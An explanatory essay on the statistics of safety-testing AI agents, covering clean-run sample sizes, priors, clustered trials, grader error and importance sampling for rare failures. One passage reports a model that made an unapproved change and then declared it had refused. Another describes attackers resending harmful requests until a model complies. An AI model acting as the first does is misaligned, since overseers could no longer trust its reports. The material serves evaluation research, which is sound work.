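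Rearranged, this means that the odds of the agent being unsafe, after the test, must be no more than 1/L. Those odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which here has the unsafe hypothesis on top, the other way up from Wald's test. The company should therefore release the agent when

likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (L × prior odds of being unsafe).

Suppose releasing an unsafe agent would cost the company $2 million and a needless delay would cost $20,000, so L is 100. If the company starts from even odds, it needs a likelihood ratio of 1/100 or less. Each clean session multiplies the ratio by (1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s). Telling a failure rate of 1% from 0.5% therefore takes 915 clean sessions. Telling 0.1% from 0.05% takes 9,204, and telling 0.01% from 0.005% takes 92,097.

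The loss ratio and the prior odds affect the number of trials only through their logarithms. When the two failure rates are 1% and 0.5%, a tenfold increase in either the loss ratio or the prior odds adds about 457 clean trials. A company that is 90% sure beforehand that its agent is safe needs 478 clean trials, and one that is only 10% sure needs 1,351. The less confident company needs less than three times as many trials, whereas making both failure rates ten times smaller makes the test about ten times longer.

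With a loss ratio of 100, the rule allows release without testing if the prior probability that the agent is unsafe is below about 1%. The refund company's 500 clean sessions raise that threshold only to 1.3%, because they give a likelihood ratio of 0.78 between rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000.

The 915-trial figure is also a best case, because it applies only if there are no failures. An agent that fails in 0.5% of sessions has only about a 1% chance of completing 915 sessions without a failure. Based on the earlier KL divergence estimate, such an agent needs about 3,000 sessions on average to reach the required ratio, so the company should plan for that many.

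### Software too reliable to test

Engineers faced the same difficulty when computers took over critical functions in aircraft, trains and nuclear plants. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) did not consider aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours too strict. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure of a given critical system over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

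In the same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to directly test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Waiting for a single failure would take an average of 1.1 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies, and budgets rarely allowed more than ten. They found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that engineers can test much faster than real time. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could be enough. The exception does not apply to flight-control computers, which receive ten or more inputs a second.

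Engineers also hoped to extrapolate from the improvement they saw as they fixed bugs. Butler and Finelli applied this to a program whose chance of failure per input had fallen from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aviation standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw similar diminishing returns in tests of a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, which a trend fitted to earlier versions would not predict.

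Littlewood and Strigini then asked whether prior knowledge could make up for limited testing. They derived the even-chance result in continuous time. An engineer who starts from ignorance must see a billion hours without a failure to have an even chance of another billion. In another example, the engineer wants an even chance of a million hours without a failure but can test for only a thousand. One prior that gives an even chance after the test already gives the system a 46% chance before it, so the thousand hours of testing add four percentage points.

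A strong prior might come from the developer's record. If all of a developer's last n projects met the standard, and nothing else is known, the expected chance that the next one will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, that chance is 92%, which leaves a lot of doubt about a system that must almost never fail. The calculation assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that software engineers had no convincing measure of similarity. They concluded that a good record followed by a long clean test gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

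One solution was to design the larger system so that it did not depend on extremely reliable software. British nuclear guidelines at the time did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back on the debate after 20 years. Computers had become fast and cheap enough to run very long simulated tests, but the doubt had shifted to whether the test equipment worked correctly and whether the output was judged correctly. They also explained that their earlier paper meant that every kind of evidence has a limit, which depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible. They rejected the common reading that no one could ever support a claim stricter than 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000.

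### How many miles a driverless car needs

Self-driving cars brought the problem to public attention. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, used the clean-run formula to calculate that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, instead of only putting a limit on it, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years.

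Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles when Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show, before release, that the cars matched human drivers' death rate. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles could be enough to compare injury rates.

By September 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had reported 271 million miles without a human driver. It estimated that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, 2026), which it described as an 82% reduction (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). These figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers.

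Chance cannot explain a gap that large, so more miles would do little to strengthen the claim about injuries. That claim now depends mainly on whether the human figure comes from comparable roads and conditions. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of about 50 million Waymo miles that also found a large difference, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers.

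The claim about deaths is harder to support. Waymo's total is close to the 275 million miles required if nobody died in a crash involving the cars. With one death, the same method requires about 435 million miles, and with two, about 578 million. The method also assumes that the cars and their surroundings stay the same, although developers usually keep updating the software. The miles came from robotaxis already on public roads, so other people shared the risk while the evidence was being collected.

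### Using the least favourable prior

A complete prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, including many the assessor knows nothing about. *Conservative Bayesian inference* instead requires the assessor to state only what they are willing to vouch for. It then finds the prior that fits those statements and gives the least confidence in the safety claim.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to Kalra and Paddock's problem. Their assessor has confidence θ that the cars have met an engineering goal, ε, of one-hundredth of the human death rate. The researchers proved that after a clean run, the worst prior has only two points. It puts probability θ exactly at the goal, which is the highest rate that still meets it. It puts the rest just above the limit, p0, where an unsafe car is hardest to detect.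 The odds that the claim is true are then

θ/(1 − θ) × ((1 − ε)/(1 − p0))ⁿ.

For 95% confidence, these odds must reach 19 to 1. The same formula works for the refund agent, with a limit of 1 in 1,000 sessions and a goal of 1 in 100,000:

| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Miles without a death to match human drivers | Clean sessions for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million | 755 |
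| 50% | 273 million | 2,973 |
| 10% | 476 million | 5,191 |
| No prior (clean-run formula) | 275 million | 2,995 |

With a loss ratio of 19, Kaur's decision rule accepts a safety claim when the odds in its favour are at least 19 to 1. An assessor who is 90% confident before testing starts with odds of 9 to 1, so the trials only have to roughly double them. An assessor who starts at 50% needs about as many trials as someone using no prior.

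The savings disappear once there is a death. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the car meets the goal and wants to show a death rate below 4.12 per billion miles. About 186 million miles without a death would be enough. With one death, Zhao and colleagues calculate that it takes 3.88 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior. The assessor hasn't said how far below the goal the death rate might be, so the worst prior after a death is one that puts the rate near zero for a car that meets the goal. Under that prior, a death is very strong evidence that the car doesn't meet it.

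The method also cannot support a claim stricter than the goal, however long the test, because the assessor has stated no confidence in any stricter claim. The worst prior for the claim "the rate is below the limit" is not the worst for estimating the average failure rate, and Zhao and colleagues show that using one in place of the other gives results that are too optimistic.

#### Carrying evidence over to a new version

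A company that updates its system would like to count the old version's failure-free record as evidence for the new one. Zhao and colleagues extended the method to this case by adding a second statement, the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support the claim that it matches human drivers, given 90% prior confidence in the goal. If the assessor is certain the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million.

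The last figure is larger than the 69 million that the old version needed from scratch, because the assessor started with 90% confidence that the old version met the goal but has said only that the new version is probably no worse. If the company has separate grounds for confidence in the new version, it should state them. Otherwise, even a modest doubt about an update can require more testing than the original claim did.

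### Where a prior for a new AI model could come from

Critics can object that nobody has good grounds for a prior about a new AI model. Kaur notes that few harm rates have been published for the most capable models, and that the rates for the most dangerous kinds of harm are contested and largely unmeasured. Littlewood and Strigini's doubts about similarity also apply, since a new model may behave differently from its predecessor in ways its developer did not plan. Zhao and colleagues accept that machine learning makes the problem worse, because engineers cannot check a trained model against its design as they can with ordinary software.

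The worst-case method does not fully answer this objection. It assumes the worst about everything the assessor leaves unspecified, but it uses the assessor's θ without checking it. If the refund company claims a θ of 90% and stops after 755 clean sessions, it reports 95% confidence in its limit. If its evidence supported a θ of only 50%, the same sessions would support only 68% confidence. A developer that wants to release its product has an incentive to overstate θ.

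Zhao and colleagues reply that the prior can be about a part of the system other than the model. Many self-driving cars have a separate safety system with a simple job, such as bringing the car to a stop, and engineers may be able to build it without machine learning and verify it by conventional methods. The refund company could similarly add a few lines of ordinary code that block any payment above the limit unless a human has approved it. Its confidence that the system meets the goal would then depend much less on the agent and mostly on that code, which it can inspect and test thoroughly.

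The company would still need a basis for the number. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how many similar, similarly verified systems turned out to be free of safety faults after long use. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, eight successes out of eight would support 90%. But in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that engineers were not collecting such records, even on how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false.

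This reply works for unauthorised payments because simple code can recognise them. Such code cannot recognise bad medical advice or subtle manipulation, so for those failures the assessor would have to trust the model itself. Unless a record justifies that trust, the clean-run formula is the safer basis for planning.

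## Dependent trials and unreliable graders

The clean-run formula assumes that sessions are independent and that the grader scores each one correctly. Real tests often break both assumptions, and the company then needs more sessions than the formula gives.

### Why a thousand runs can count for a few hundred

Suppose the refund company gets 1,000 sessions by writing 40 scenarios and rewording each 25 ways. If the agent correctly handles an angry customer who has lost a receipt, it will probably also do so when the customer's message is worded slightly differently. The 25 sessions from the same scenario form a *cluster*, and each extra session in it provides less information than a session from a new scenario.

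The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures how alike the outcomes within a cluster are. If each scenario has its own failure rate, and the average of those rates is p, then

ρ = (variance of the scenarios' failure rates) / (p(1 − p)).

It is 0 if every scenario has the same failure rate, and 1 if each scenario either always fails or never does.

With m sessions per cluster, each outcome is correlated with m − 1 others. This multiplies the variance of the measured failure rate by the *design effect*,

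1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of sessions by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent sessions that would measure the rate equally well. In Kaur's two examples, where ρ is 0.1, clusters of 10 have a design effect of 1.9 and clusters of 25 have one of 3.4. The company's 1,000 sessions are therefore equivalent to about 294 independent ones. However many times it reworded the same 40 scenarios, the effective sample size would never exceed 40/ρ, or 400.

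Published estimates of ρ for repeated runs of the same task are mostly above 0.1. Khurdi pooled 100 combinations of model and task and found 0.21 for damage by AI agents. Khurdi also cites 0.48 for scores on another agent benchmark, ClawsBench. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports values from 0.59 to 0.95 on a coding benchmark.

| What the testers repeated | ρ | What ten runs of one task are worth | The most that any number of runs can be worth |
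|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks, scored for damage | 0.21 | 3.4 runs | 4.7 runs |
| ClawsBench tasks | 0.48 | 1.9 runs | 2.1 runs |
| Coding problems | 0.59 to 0.95 | 1.0 to 1.6 runs | 1.1 to 1.7 runs |

Khurdi warns against comparing such figures closely, because they come from different models, tasks and kinds of score. A company should estimate ρ from its own pilot runs.

A high ρ can also be a good sign, because it means the agent behaves consistently on the same task, which is why repeating a task reveals little more about the agent. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) recommend publishing ρ alongside accuracy, because it separates differences between tasks from an agent's inconsistency on the same task.

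Sessions can also be dependent because they share equipment. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, scores on one coding benchmark differed by 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and the fewest computing resources. That benchmark measures ability, but an agent that runs out of memory or time may also fail in unsafe ways. If the company runs its whole test on one setup, all 1,000 sessions form a single cluster, and even a ρ of 0.01 would cut the effective sample size to 91. The company can reduce this dependence by spreading the sessions across the setups that customers will use.

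### Clean runs need a fuller model

The design effect describes variance, so it works best when a test produces a fair number of failures. Kaur calls it a first-order heuristic and advises against putting the effective sample size into the exact Clopper–Pearson formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials.

A *beta-binomial model* handles clean runs better. It assumes that the scenarios' failure rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, and calculates the chance of a clean run directly. If all 1,000 of the company's sessions are clean, the 95% upper limit depends heavily on the assumptions:

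| Assumption about the 40 scenarios | Upper limit on the average failure rate |
|---|---|
| All sessions are independent | 0.30% |
| Beta-binomial with ρ = 0.1 | 0.61% |
| ρ = 0.1, and scenarios either never fail or share one failure rate | 0.82% |
| Design effect with ρ = 0.1 | 1.0% |
| Nothing known about ρ | 7.2% |

In the third row, about 1 scenario in 13 fails about 11% of the time and the others never fail. This pattern gives the highest chance of a run with no failures of any pattern with the same average failure rate and the same ρ, so 0.82% is a safe limit if ρ is 0.1. The last row counts each scenario as a single trial, which is always valid if the company drew its scenarios at random from the population in its claim.

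A test with no failures can't show which row is right, because estimating ρ requires some failures. The company has to use an estimate of ρ from an earlier version of the agent or a similar system, and a cautious company would choose a value near the top of the plausible range.

When trials are clustered in several layers, such as repeated runs of each rewording, several rewordings of each scenario, and several scenarios for each kind of complaint, the company needs a *hierarchical model*, which estimates the variation at each layer. This model also works when clusters differ greatly in size. It still needs a reasonable number of scenarios, because three or four are too few to estimate reliably how much scenarios vary.

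### Prompts, responses and campaigns

The Claude 2 model card reports four flagged prompts out of 328, with five responses to each prompt. The claim these figures support depends on whether the unit is the prompt or the response. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the failure rate per prompt.

The four failures are prompts, so it is a mistake to divide them by the 1,640 responses. Doing so gives a rate of 0.24% and an upper limit of 0.62%, a fifth of the correct limit. If Anthropic counted a prompt as a failure when at least one response was harmful, the four prompts could have produced anywhere from 4 to 20 harmful responses, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total. Kaur notes that, according to the card, about half the responses to one of the four prompts failed, so the failed responses were clustered.

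The right unit depends on the claim. The rate per response describes the risk for an ordinary user who sends a prompt once, but an attacker can resend the same prompt until it works.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how much repeating a harmful request helps an attacker. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four small open-weight models, 20 times each, at four settings of temperature, which controls how random the wording is. In 454 combinations of model and request, the model complied at least once. Half of those combinations would take an attacker no more than about two attempts on average, and 69% no more than five. For a claim about attackers, the company should therefore count each request as one trial, allow a stated number of attempts, and score the trial as a failure if the model complies on any attempt.

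In red-teaming, each campaign counts as one trial. Suppose ten campaigns of 100 probes each find nothing. Treating the probes as independent trials gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the chance that a probe succeeds, but the ten campaigns support only an upper limit of 26% on the chance that a campaign succeeds. The 26% figure also assumes that the campaigns are independent, which by Kaur's definition means that each starts from scratch with a different operator or random seed, and without access to what the others learned.

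### More scenarios or more runs of each

If new scenarios cost nothing, the company should use each one only once, because a new scenario always provides at least as much information about the average failure rate as another run of an old one. Scenarios usually do cost something, since someone has to write them and set up the customer accounts. For a fixed budget, the most precise estimate comes from running each scenario m times, where

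m = √[(cost of a new scenario / cost of a run) × (1 − ρ)/ρ].

Suppose a scenario costs $20 to write, a run costs $1 and ρ is 0.2. The formula gives about nine runs per scenario. With $10,000, the company can afford 344 scenarios and 3,096 runs, for an effective sample size of about 1,190. If it ran each scenario once, it could afford 476 scenarios, for an effective sample size of 476. If it ran each one 100 times, it could afford only 83 scenarios, and its 8,300 runs would give an effective sample size of about 400. If ρ were 0.6, the formula would give about four runs per scenario.

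Repeated runs become more valuable when the company wants to know which scenarios are dangerous. Khurdi calculated that a single run on a task the model is known to fail looks clean 80% of the time, across 13 combinations of model and task in the development set. The figure was 57.5% in a held-out set, which had only five combinations, fewer than the minimum of eight that Khurdi had fixed in advance. For the most capable model's one dangerous task, testers would need 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the damage at least once.

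These miss rates depend on the tasks, which Khurdi wrote to produce damage often enough to study, so they do not show how common such faults are in ordinary work. The development figure also covers only combinations that failed at least once in eight runs, so it leaves out most of the rarer faults, which a single run would miss even more often.

*evalpower*, a free Python package based on Khurdi's study, makes the same calculations from any table of passes and failures. In its example, one task failed in 4 of 16 runs, and at that rate 11 runs would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Another task passed all 16 runs, which rules out only failure rates above about 17%. The package applies these formulas to one task at a time, so clustering between tasks does not affect the results.

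Larsen asked how many runs it takes to give each prompt the right label. Another language model judged whether each response refused, partly complied or fully complied. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the most common verdict of all 20 runs 92.5% of the time, three runs matched it 95.1% of the time, and ten runs matched it 97.8% of the time. Single runs matched the most common verdict of five runs 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1.

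For a safety claim, agreement with the most common verdict is a weak standard. In Larsen's data, 20 runs of one request for a copyrighted passage produced ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full ones, so the request was labelled "refuse". Ten runs are usually enough to find the most common verdict, but 60% of ten-run tests would miss a failure that occurs in 5% of runs. A single run per prompt does not bias the average failure rate, though, because lucky passes and unlucky failures balance out over many prompts.

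Comparing models can take still more repetition. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on a benchmark of software repairs. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run of the benchmark they picked, so a reported improvement of two or three points could be noise. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that for many common metrics, even five to ten responses per item from each model and each team of human raters are too few for a reliable significance test. Most evaluations collect fewer responses than that.

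### Failures that the grader misses

The *sensitivity* of a grader, s, is the probability that it flags a session that really was a failure. If it never flags a good session by mistake, a session produces a flag with probability s × p, and the chance of n sessions without a flag is (1 − s × p)ⁿ. The clean-run formula then becomes

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − s × p0), or about 3/(s × p0).

Missed failures therefore multiply the number of trials needed by about 1/s. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, the company needs 2,995 clean sessions with a perfect grader, 3,328 with a grader with 90% sensitivity, and 5,990 with a grader with 50% sensitivity.

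A grader that checks the wrong evidence can have far lower sensitivity than testers expect. Anthropic distinguishes a trial's transcript, which records everything the agent wrote and did, from its outcome, which is the final state of the environment. For example, an agent can write that it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation.

The opposite happened in Khurdi's study. Llama 3.3 70B made the unapproved change in 12 of 16 runs of the task that required board approval, and in all 12 it also declared that it had refused. A grader that relied on the declaration would have had a sensitivity of zero, and no number of trials would have exposed the fault.

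Sensitivity also depends on the system under test. The software environment that Khurdi used has its own checks for whether an agent reached its goal. On the approval task, those checks passed 21 of 58 damaging runs because they did not inspect the database fields where the damage occurred. For the three held-out models, they passed 18 of 20 damaging runs. If the company measured a sensitivity of 64% on one set of models and then tested a model for which the sensitivity was 10%, it would run about a sixth of the sessions it needed.

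The refund company can avoid most of this by reading the payment ledger instead of the conversation. If it also wants to limit how often the agent misleads customers, a person or a program has to judge the text, because no ledger records that. Companies increasingly give that job to another AI model. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* describes how another AI model reviewed about 4,100 simulated sessions with Claude Sonnet 5.5 for eight kinds of misleading behaviour.

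### False alarms

A grader also has a *false-alarm rate*, f, the probability that it flags a session with no failure. The share of sessions it flags is then

apparent failure rate = s × p + f × (1 − p).

This is a simple case of the model that Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing*, use for AI graders in general.

Suppose the grader's sensitivity is 90% and its false-alarm rate is 1%. The apparent failure rate is then 1% for an agent that never fails, 1.009% for one that fails once in 10,000 sessions, and 1.089% for one at the company's limit of 1 in 1,000. In 2,995 sessions, the grader would flag a perfect agent about 30 times, so the agent would fail the clean-run test.

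The company can correct for false alarms by solving the equation for p:

p = (apparent rate − f) / (s − f).

The correction removes the bias but not the noise. If the grader flags 110 of 10,000 sessions, the corrected estimate is 0.11%, but its standard error is 0.12 percentage points, so the true rate could be zero or three times the limit of 1 in 1,000. By the fixed-size formula from earlier, a perfect agent needs about 82,000 sessions to have an 80% chance of passing a test at that limit, 27 times as many as with a perfect grader.

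Even that calculation assumes the company knows f exactly. An error of 0.09 percentage points in f is as large as the difference between a perfect agent and one at the limit. Measuring f to within 0.02 percentage points would take about 950,000 sessions known to be harmless.

In practice, graders disagree by much more than that. Larsen had two language models judge the same 35,005 responses. Llama 3.1 70B judged that 5.6% of them fully complied with the harmful request, while Claude 3.5 Haiku judged that 8.3% did. If Haiku's verdicts were correct, Llama's sensitivity would be 49%. If Llama's were correct, Haiku would have a sensitivity of 72% and a false-alarm rate of 4.5%. Larsen did not compare either model with human judgments, so we cannot tell from the data which is closer to the truth.

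Asking the same grader again helps only a little. Repeated verdicts can average out a grader's random errors, and some errors are random: Haiku gave different labels to 3.6% of pairs of identical responses from one model. But most errors recur. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that one model grader's verdicts on the same item had an intraclass correlation between 0.50 and 0.93 on the VerifyBench benchmark. Ten verdicts therefore gave only as much information as 1.1 to 1.8 independent ones. Treating them as ten independent verdicts would understate the standard error by a factor of almost three.

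### Combining a model grader with human judgment

The easiest remedy for false alarms is to have a person check every flagged session. If the person is always right, no false alarms remain, and the company needs only 3,328 sessions at a sensitivity of 90%. The person would have to check about 33 flagged sessions, which is much easier than running 82,000 sessions.

To estimate how many failures the grader misses, the company could prepare 50 sessions that each contain a known failure and mix them in with the others. This is better than checking a random sample of unflagged sessions, because an agent whose failure rate is at the limit would have an undetected failure in only about 1 session in 10,000. If the grader flags 45 of the 50, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the one-sided 95% lower confidence limit is only 80%, which raises the requirement to 3,744 sessions. This figure allows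 a 5% risk of error in the sensitivity as well as a 5% risk in the test. To keep the combined risk at 5%, the company could allow 2.5% for each, and would need about 4,700 sessions.

For more common failures, the company can have people judge a random sample and use their judgments to correct the model's estimate for all the sessions. Ham and colleagues describe this established method, called *prediction-powered inference*. Suppose a model grader flags 6% of 10,000 sessions as misleading. People then judge 500 of those sessions and find that the grader raised ten false alarms and missed five failures. The grader's count in the sample is too high by five, or one percentage point, so the corrected estimate is 5%. Its standard error is 0.81 percentage points, compared with 0.97 for the 500 human judgments alone. The model's verdicts add about as much precision as 230 more human judgments would.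 The method would add little precision for a failure that occurs once in 1,000 sessions, because a sample of 500 would probably contain one failure or none.

#### The least that mixed grading can cost

Ham and colleagues extended Wald's lower bound on the number of trials needed to tell two failure rates apart to the cost of doing so with any combination of AI and human grading. Each session can be graded by a model, by a human, or by a model and then a human. Each option has its own price and provides a different amount of evidence. The bound is the cost of the cheapest mix that provides enough evidence to tell the rates apart.

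A human judgment reveals a session's true label, so a model's verdict on the same session adds no further evidence. The model's verdict can still be used to identify which sessions are worth having a human judge.

Take an unsafe rate of 1%, a safe rate of 0.1%, and 5% errors, which require 2.65 nats of evidence. The grader again has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. If the agent is safe, a human judgment supplies 0.37 nats on average after a flag but only 0.0007 nats after an unflagged session, more than 500 times less. Suppose that a human judgment costs $10 and a model's verdict costs 10 cents:

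| Method of grading | Evidence per session, in nats | Minimum average sessions | Average human judgments | Grading cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person judges every session | 0.0067 | 393 | 393 | $3,930 |
| A model judges every session | 0.0020 | 1,300 | 0 | $130 |
| A model judges every session and a person checks the flags | 0.0061 | 437 | 5 | $91 |

Checking the flags recovers 90% of the evidence that full human grading would supply. The saving compared with using the model alone is larger when the company includes the cost of running sessions. Ham and colleagues' bound includes this cost and assumes that the testers choose the number of sessions in advance. That number must be at least as large as a fixed-size test with perfect grading would need.

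Their method, SCALE, keeps a running total of evidence, as in Wald's test. It uses the total so far and the model's verdict to choose whether the model, a person, or both grade each session. If the sessions run out before the total reaches either line, the testers determine the result with a fixed-size test they chose beforehand. Ham and colleagues proved that SCALE keeps both error rates within their limits at any sample size, and that its cost approaches the lower bound as the permitted error rates shrink. In their simulations, it cost up to 39% less than the cheaper of all-human and all-AI grading. The saving nearly vanished when human judgments were very cheap or very expensive.

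The guarantee assumes that human judgments are always right and that the testers know the model grader's error rates. When those rates are unknown, Ham and colleagues add a pilot in which a person and the model grade the same sessions. If the agent failed once in 1,000 sessions, a random pilot of 500 would contain half a failure on average, too few to estimate the grader's sensitivity. The company would have to plant failures in the pilot that resemble the ones its agent really makes. Ham and colleagues cite a study of 11 AI judges in which apologetic or wordy phrasing substantially changed the verdicts, so a grader that catches a bluntly worded failure may miss the same failure in a polite message.

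## Estimating failures too rare to observe

Some failures do so much harm that a limit of 1 in 1,000 is far too loose. Suppose the refund company worries that its agent could empty the company's bank account, and limits that failure to 1 in a million sessions. By the clean-run formula, it needs about three million sessions without the failure. If each session takes a minute, 100 copies of the agent running day and night would take three weeks to complete them. Measuring the rate would take even longer. If the true rate is 1 in a million, estimating it with a standard error of 20% of its value requires about 25 failures, and therefore about 25 million sessions.

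Researchers have found ways to learn more from each run, but these methods require assumptions that plain sampling does not. The right method depends partly on why the failure is rare. An agent might respond badly to an ordinary message once in a million times, or almost every time to a message that customers hardly ever send.

### Sampling from a model that fails more often

*Importance sampling* estimates one model's failure rate from another model's failures. The testers make a less safe version of the model, in which the failure is common, and then correct for having used it:

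1. Send a message to the less safe version k times and grade every reply.
2. For each reply x that is a failure, calculate its probability under the original model, p(x), and under the less safe version, q(x).
3. Give that failure a weight of p(x)/q(x).
4. Add up the weights of all the failures and divide by k.

The less safe version produces reply x with probability q(x), and each appearance counts for p(x)/q(x). So on average the reply contributes the correct amount, p(x), to the estimate.

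Suppose the refund agent can approve a forbidden payment in two ways. In response to a certain message, it writes "Approved" in 8 of 100,000 replies and "Payment sent" in 2 of 100,000, so its failure rate is 1 in 10,000. The less safe version writes each phrase in 20% of its replies. The weights are then 0.0004 and 0.0001. In 100 replies from the less safe version, the testers would expect to see each phrase 20 times, which gives an estimate of

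(20 × 0.0004 + 20 × 0.0001) / 100 = 0.0001.

The standard error is about 15% of the true rate. Plain sampling would need about 417,000 replies to do as well.

The method works only if the less safe version can produce every failure that the original can. If the less safe version never wrote "Payment sent", the estimate would settle at 8 in 100,000, and the results would not show that a fifth of the failures were missing. The estimate is also unreliable if the less safe version writes the phrase only once in 10,000 replies, because the weight is then 0.2. A test of 100 replies would miss the phrase 99% of the time, and when the phrase did appear, the estimate would be about 20 times too high.

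Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used importance sampling to find rare inputs. They left the model unchanged and drew inputs from a distribution that made the chosen output more likely. Their models were tiny, with one to four layers, and a "failure" meant that the model ranked one particular token (a word or part of a word) as the most likely to come next. The true probabilities ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, and each method had a budget of about 65,000 runs, so plain sampling would usually have missed the event.

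Importance sampling did better than *activation extrapolation*, which fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activity and calculates how often that activity would produce the output. Both did better than plain sampling. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did the work, acknowledges that the setting is unrealistic, since a developer could block a dangerous single-token output with a filter.

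*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applied importance sampling to complete replies. The researchers sent each of 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models 10,000 times. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its single most probable reply, but with 74% at least once in 10,000 attempts. The researchers then made less safe versions of the models by weakening the internal signal that leads a model to refuse, and sampled 1,000 replies per request from them. Most of the resulting estimates agreed with those from the 10,000 attempts on the original models.

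Overall, importance sampling matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. Angell and colleagues report that it needs only 500 replies to estimate a failure rate of around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 replies from plain sampling would usually contain no failures.

The evidence for this saving is weaker at lower failure rates. When the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the comparison test of 10,000 plain replies has a 37% chance of containing no failures, and the researchers left requests with no failures out of the comparison. They report one estimate as low as 5 in a trillion, which nobody could check by plain sampling. The refund company's limit of 1 in a million is also well below the rates at which they could verify the method.

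A request's failure rate can change greatly with its wording. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request, rewording raised the estimated failure rate of the model Phi-4 from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. For another model, the estimate was exactly zero for the original wording but 14% for one rewording. The company therefore has to estimate the rates for many messages and average them, weighting each by how often customers send that message.

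### Why long replies cause trouble

A language model generates one token at a time, so the probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. The weight is also a product with one factor per token, so small differences between the two models compound.

Suppose that at each token the ratio of the two models' probabilities is equally likely to be 1.1 or 0.9. The average weight is 1 whatever the length of the reply. After 100 tokens, the weights vary enough that 1,000 replies provide about as much information as 370 unweighted ones. After 1,000 tokens, the typical weight is below 0.01 and a few enormous weights keep the average at 1, so it takes about 21,000 replies to provide as much information as one unweighted reply.

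Making the altered model less safe can therefore backfire. It produces more failures, but its replies also differ more from the original model's, so the weights vary more. Angell and colleagues reduced the problem in two ways:

- They blended the two models at every token. If the original supplies 20% of the blend, the ratio for one token can never exceed 5.
- They used the less safe version for only the first part of the reply and then switched back to the original. Every token after the switch has a ratio of 1 and leaves the weight unchanged.

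The researchers chose each model's settings by testing many combinations on a tenth of the requests. For all five models, these settings gave smaller errors than the alternatives they tried.

Switching back works well when the opening words largely decide whether the model will comply. It would help less with an agent that handles a session correctly for 40 steps and then makes a forbidden payment. Angell and colleagues give a formula for multi-turn conversations that multiplies the weights for all the agent's replies. The probabilities of a simulated customer's messages cancel out because the customer behaves the same way with both models. Angell and colleagues did not test this formula or try the method on models that reason before answering.

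The method also requires access to the model's internals and to the probability of every token. A company that rents its model from a developer may have neither.

#### Moving runs to where failures seem likely

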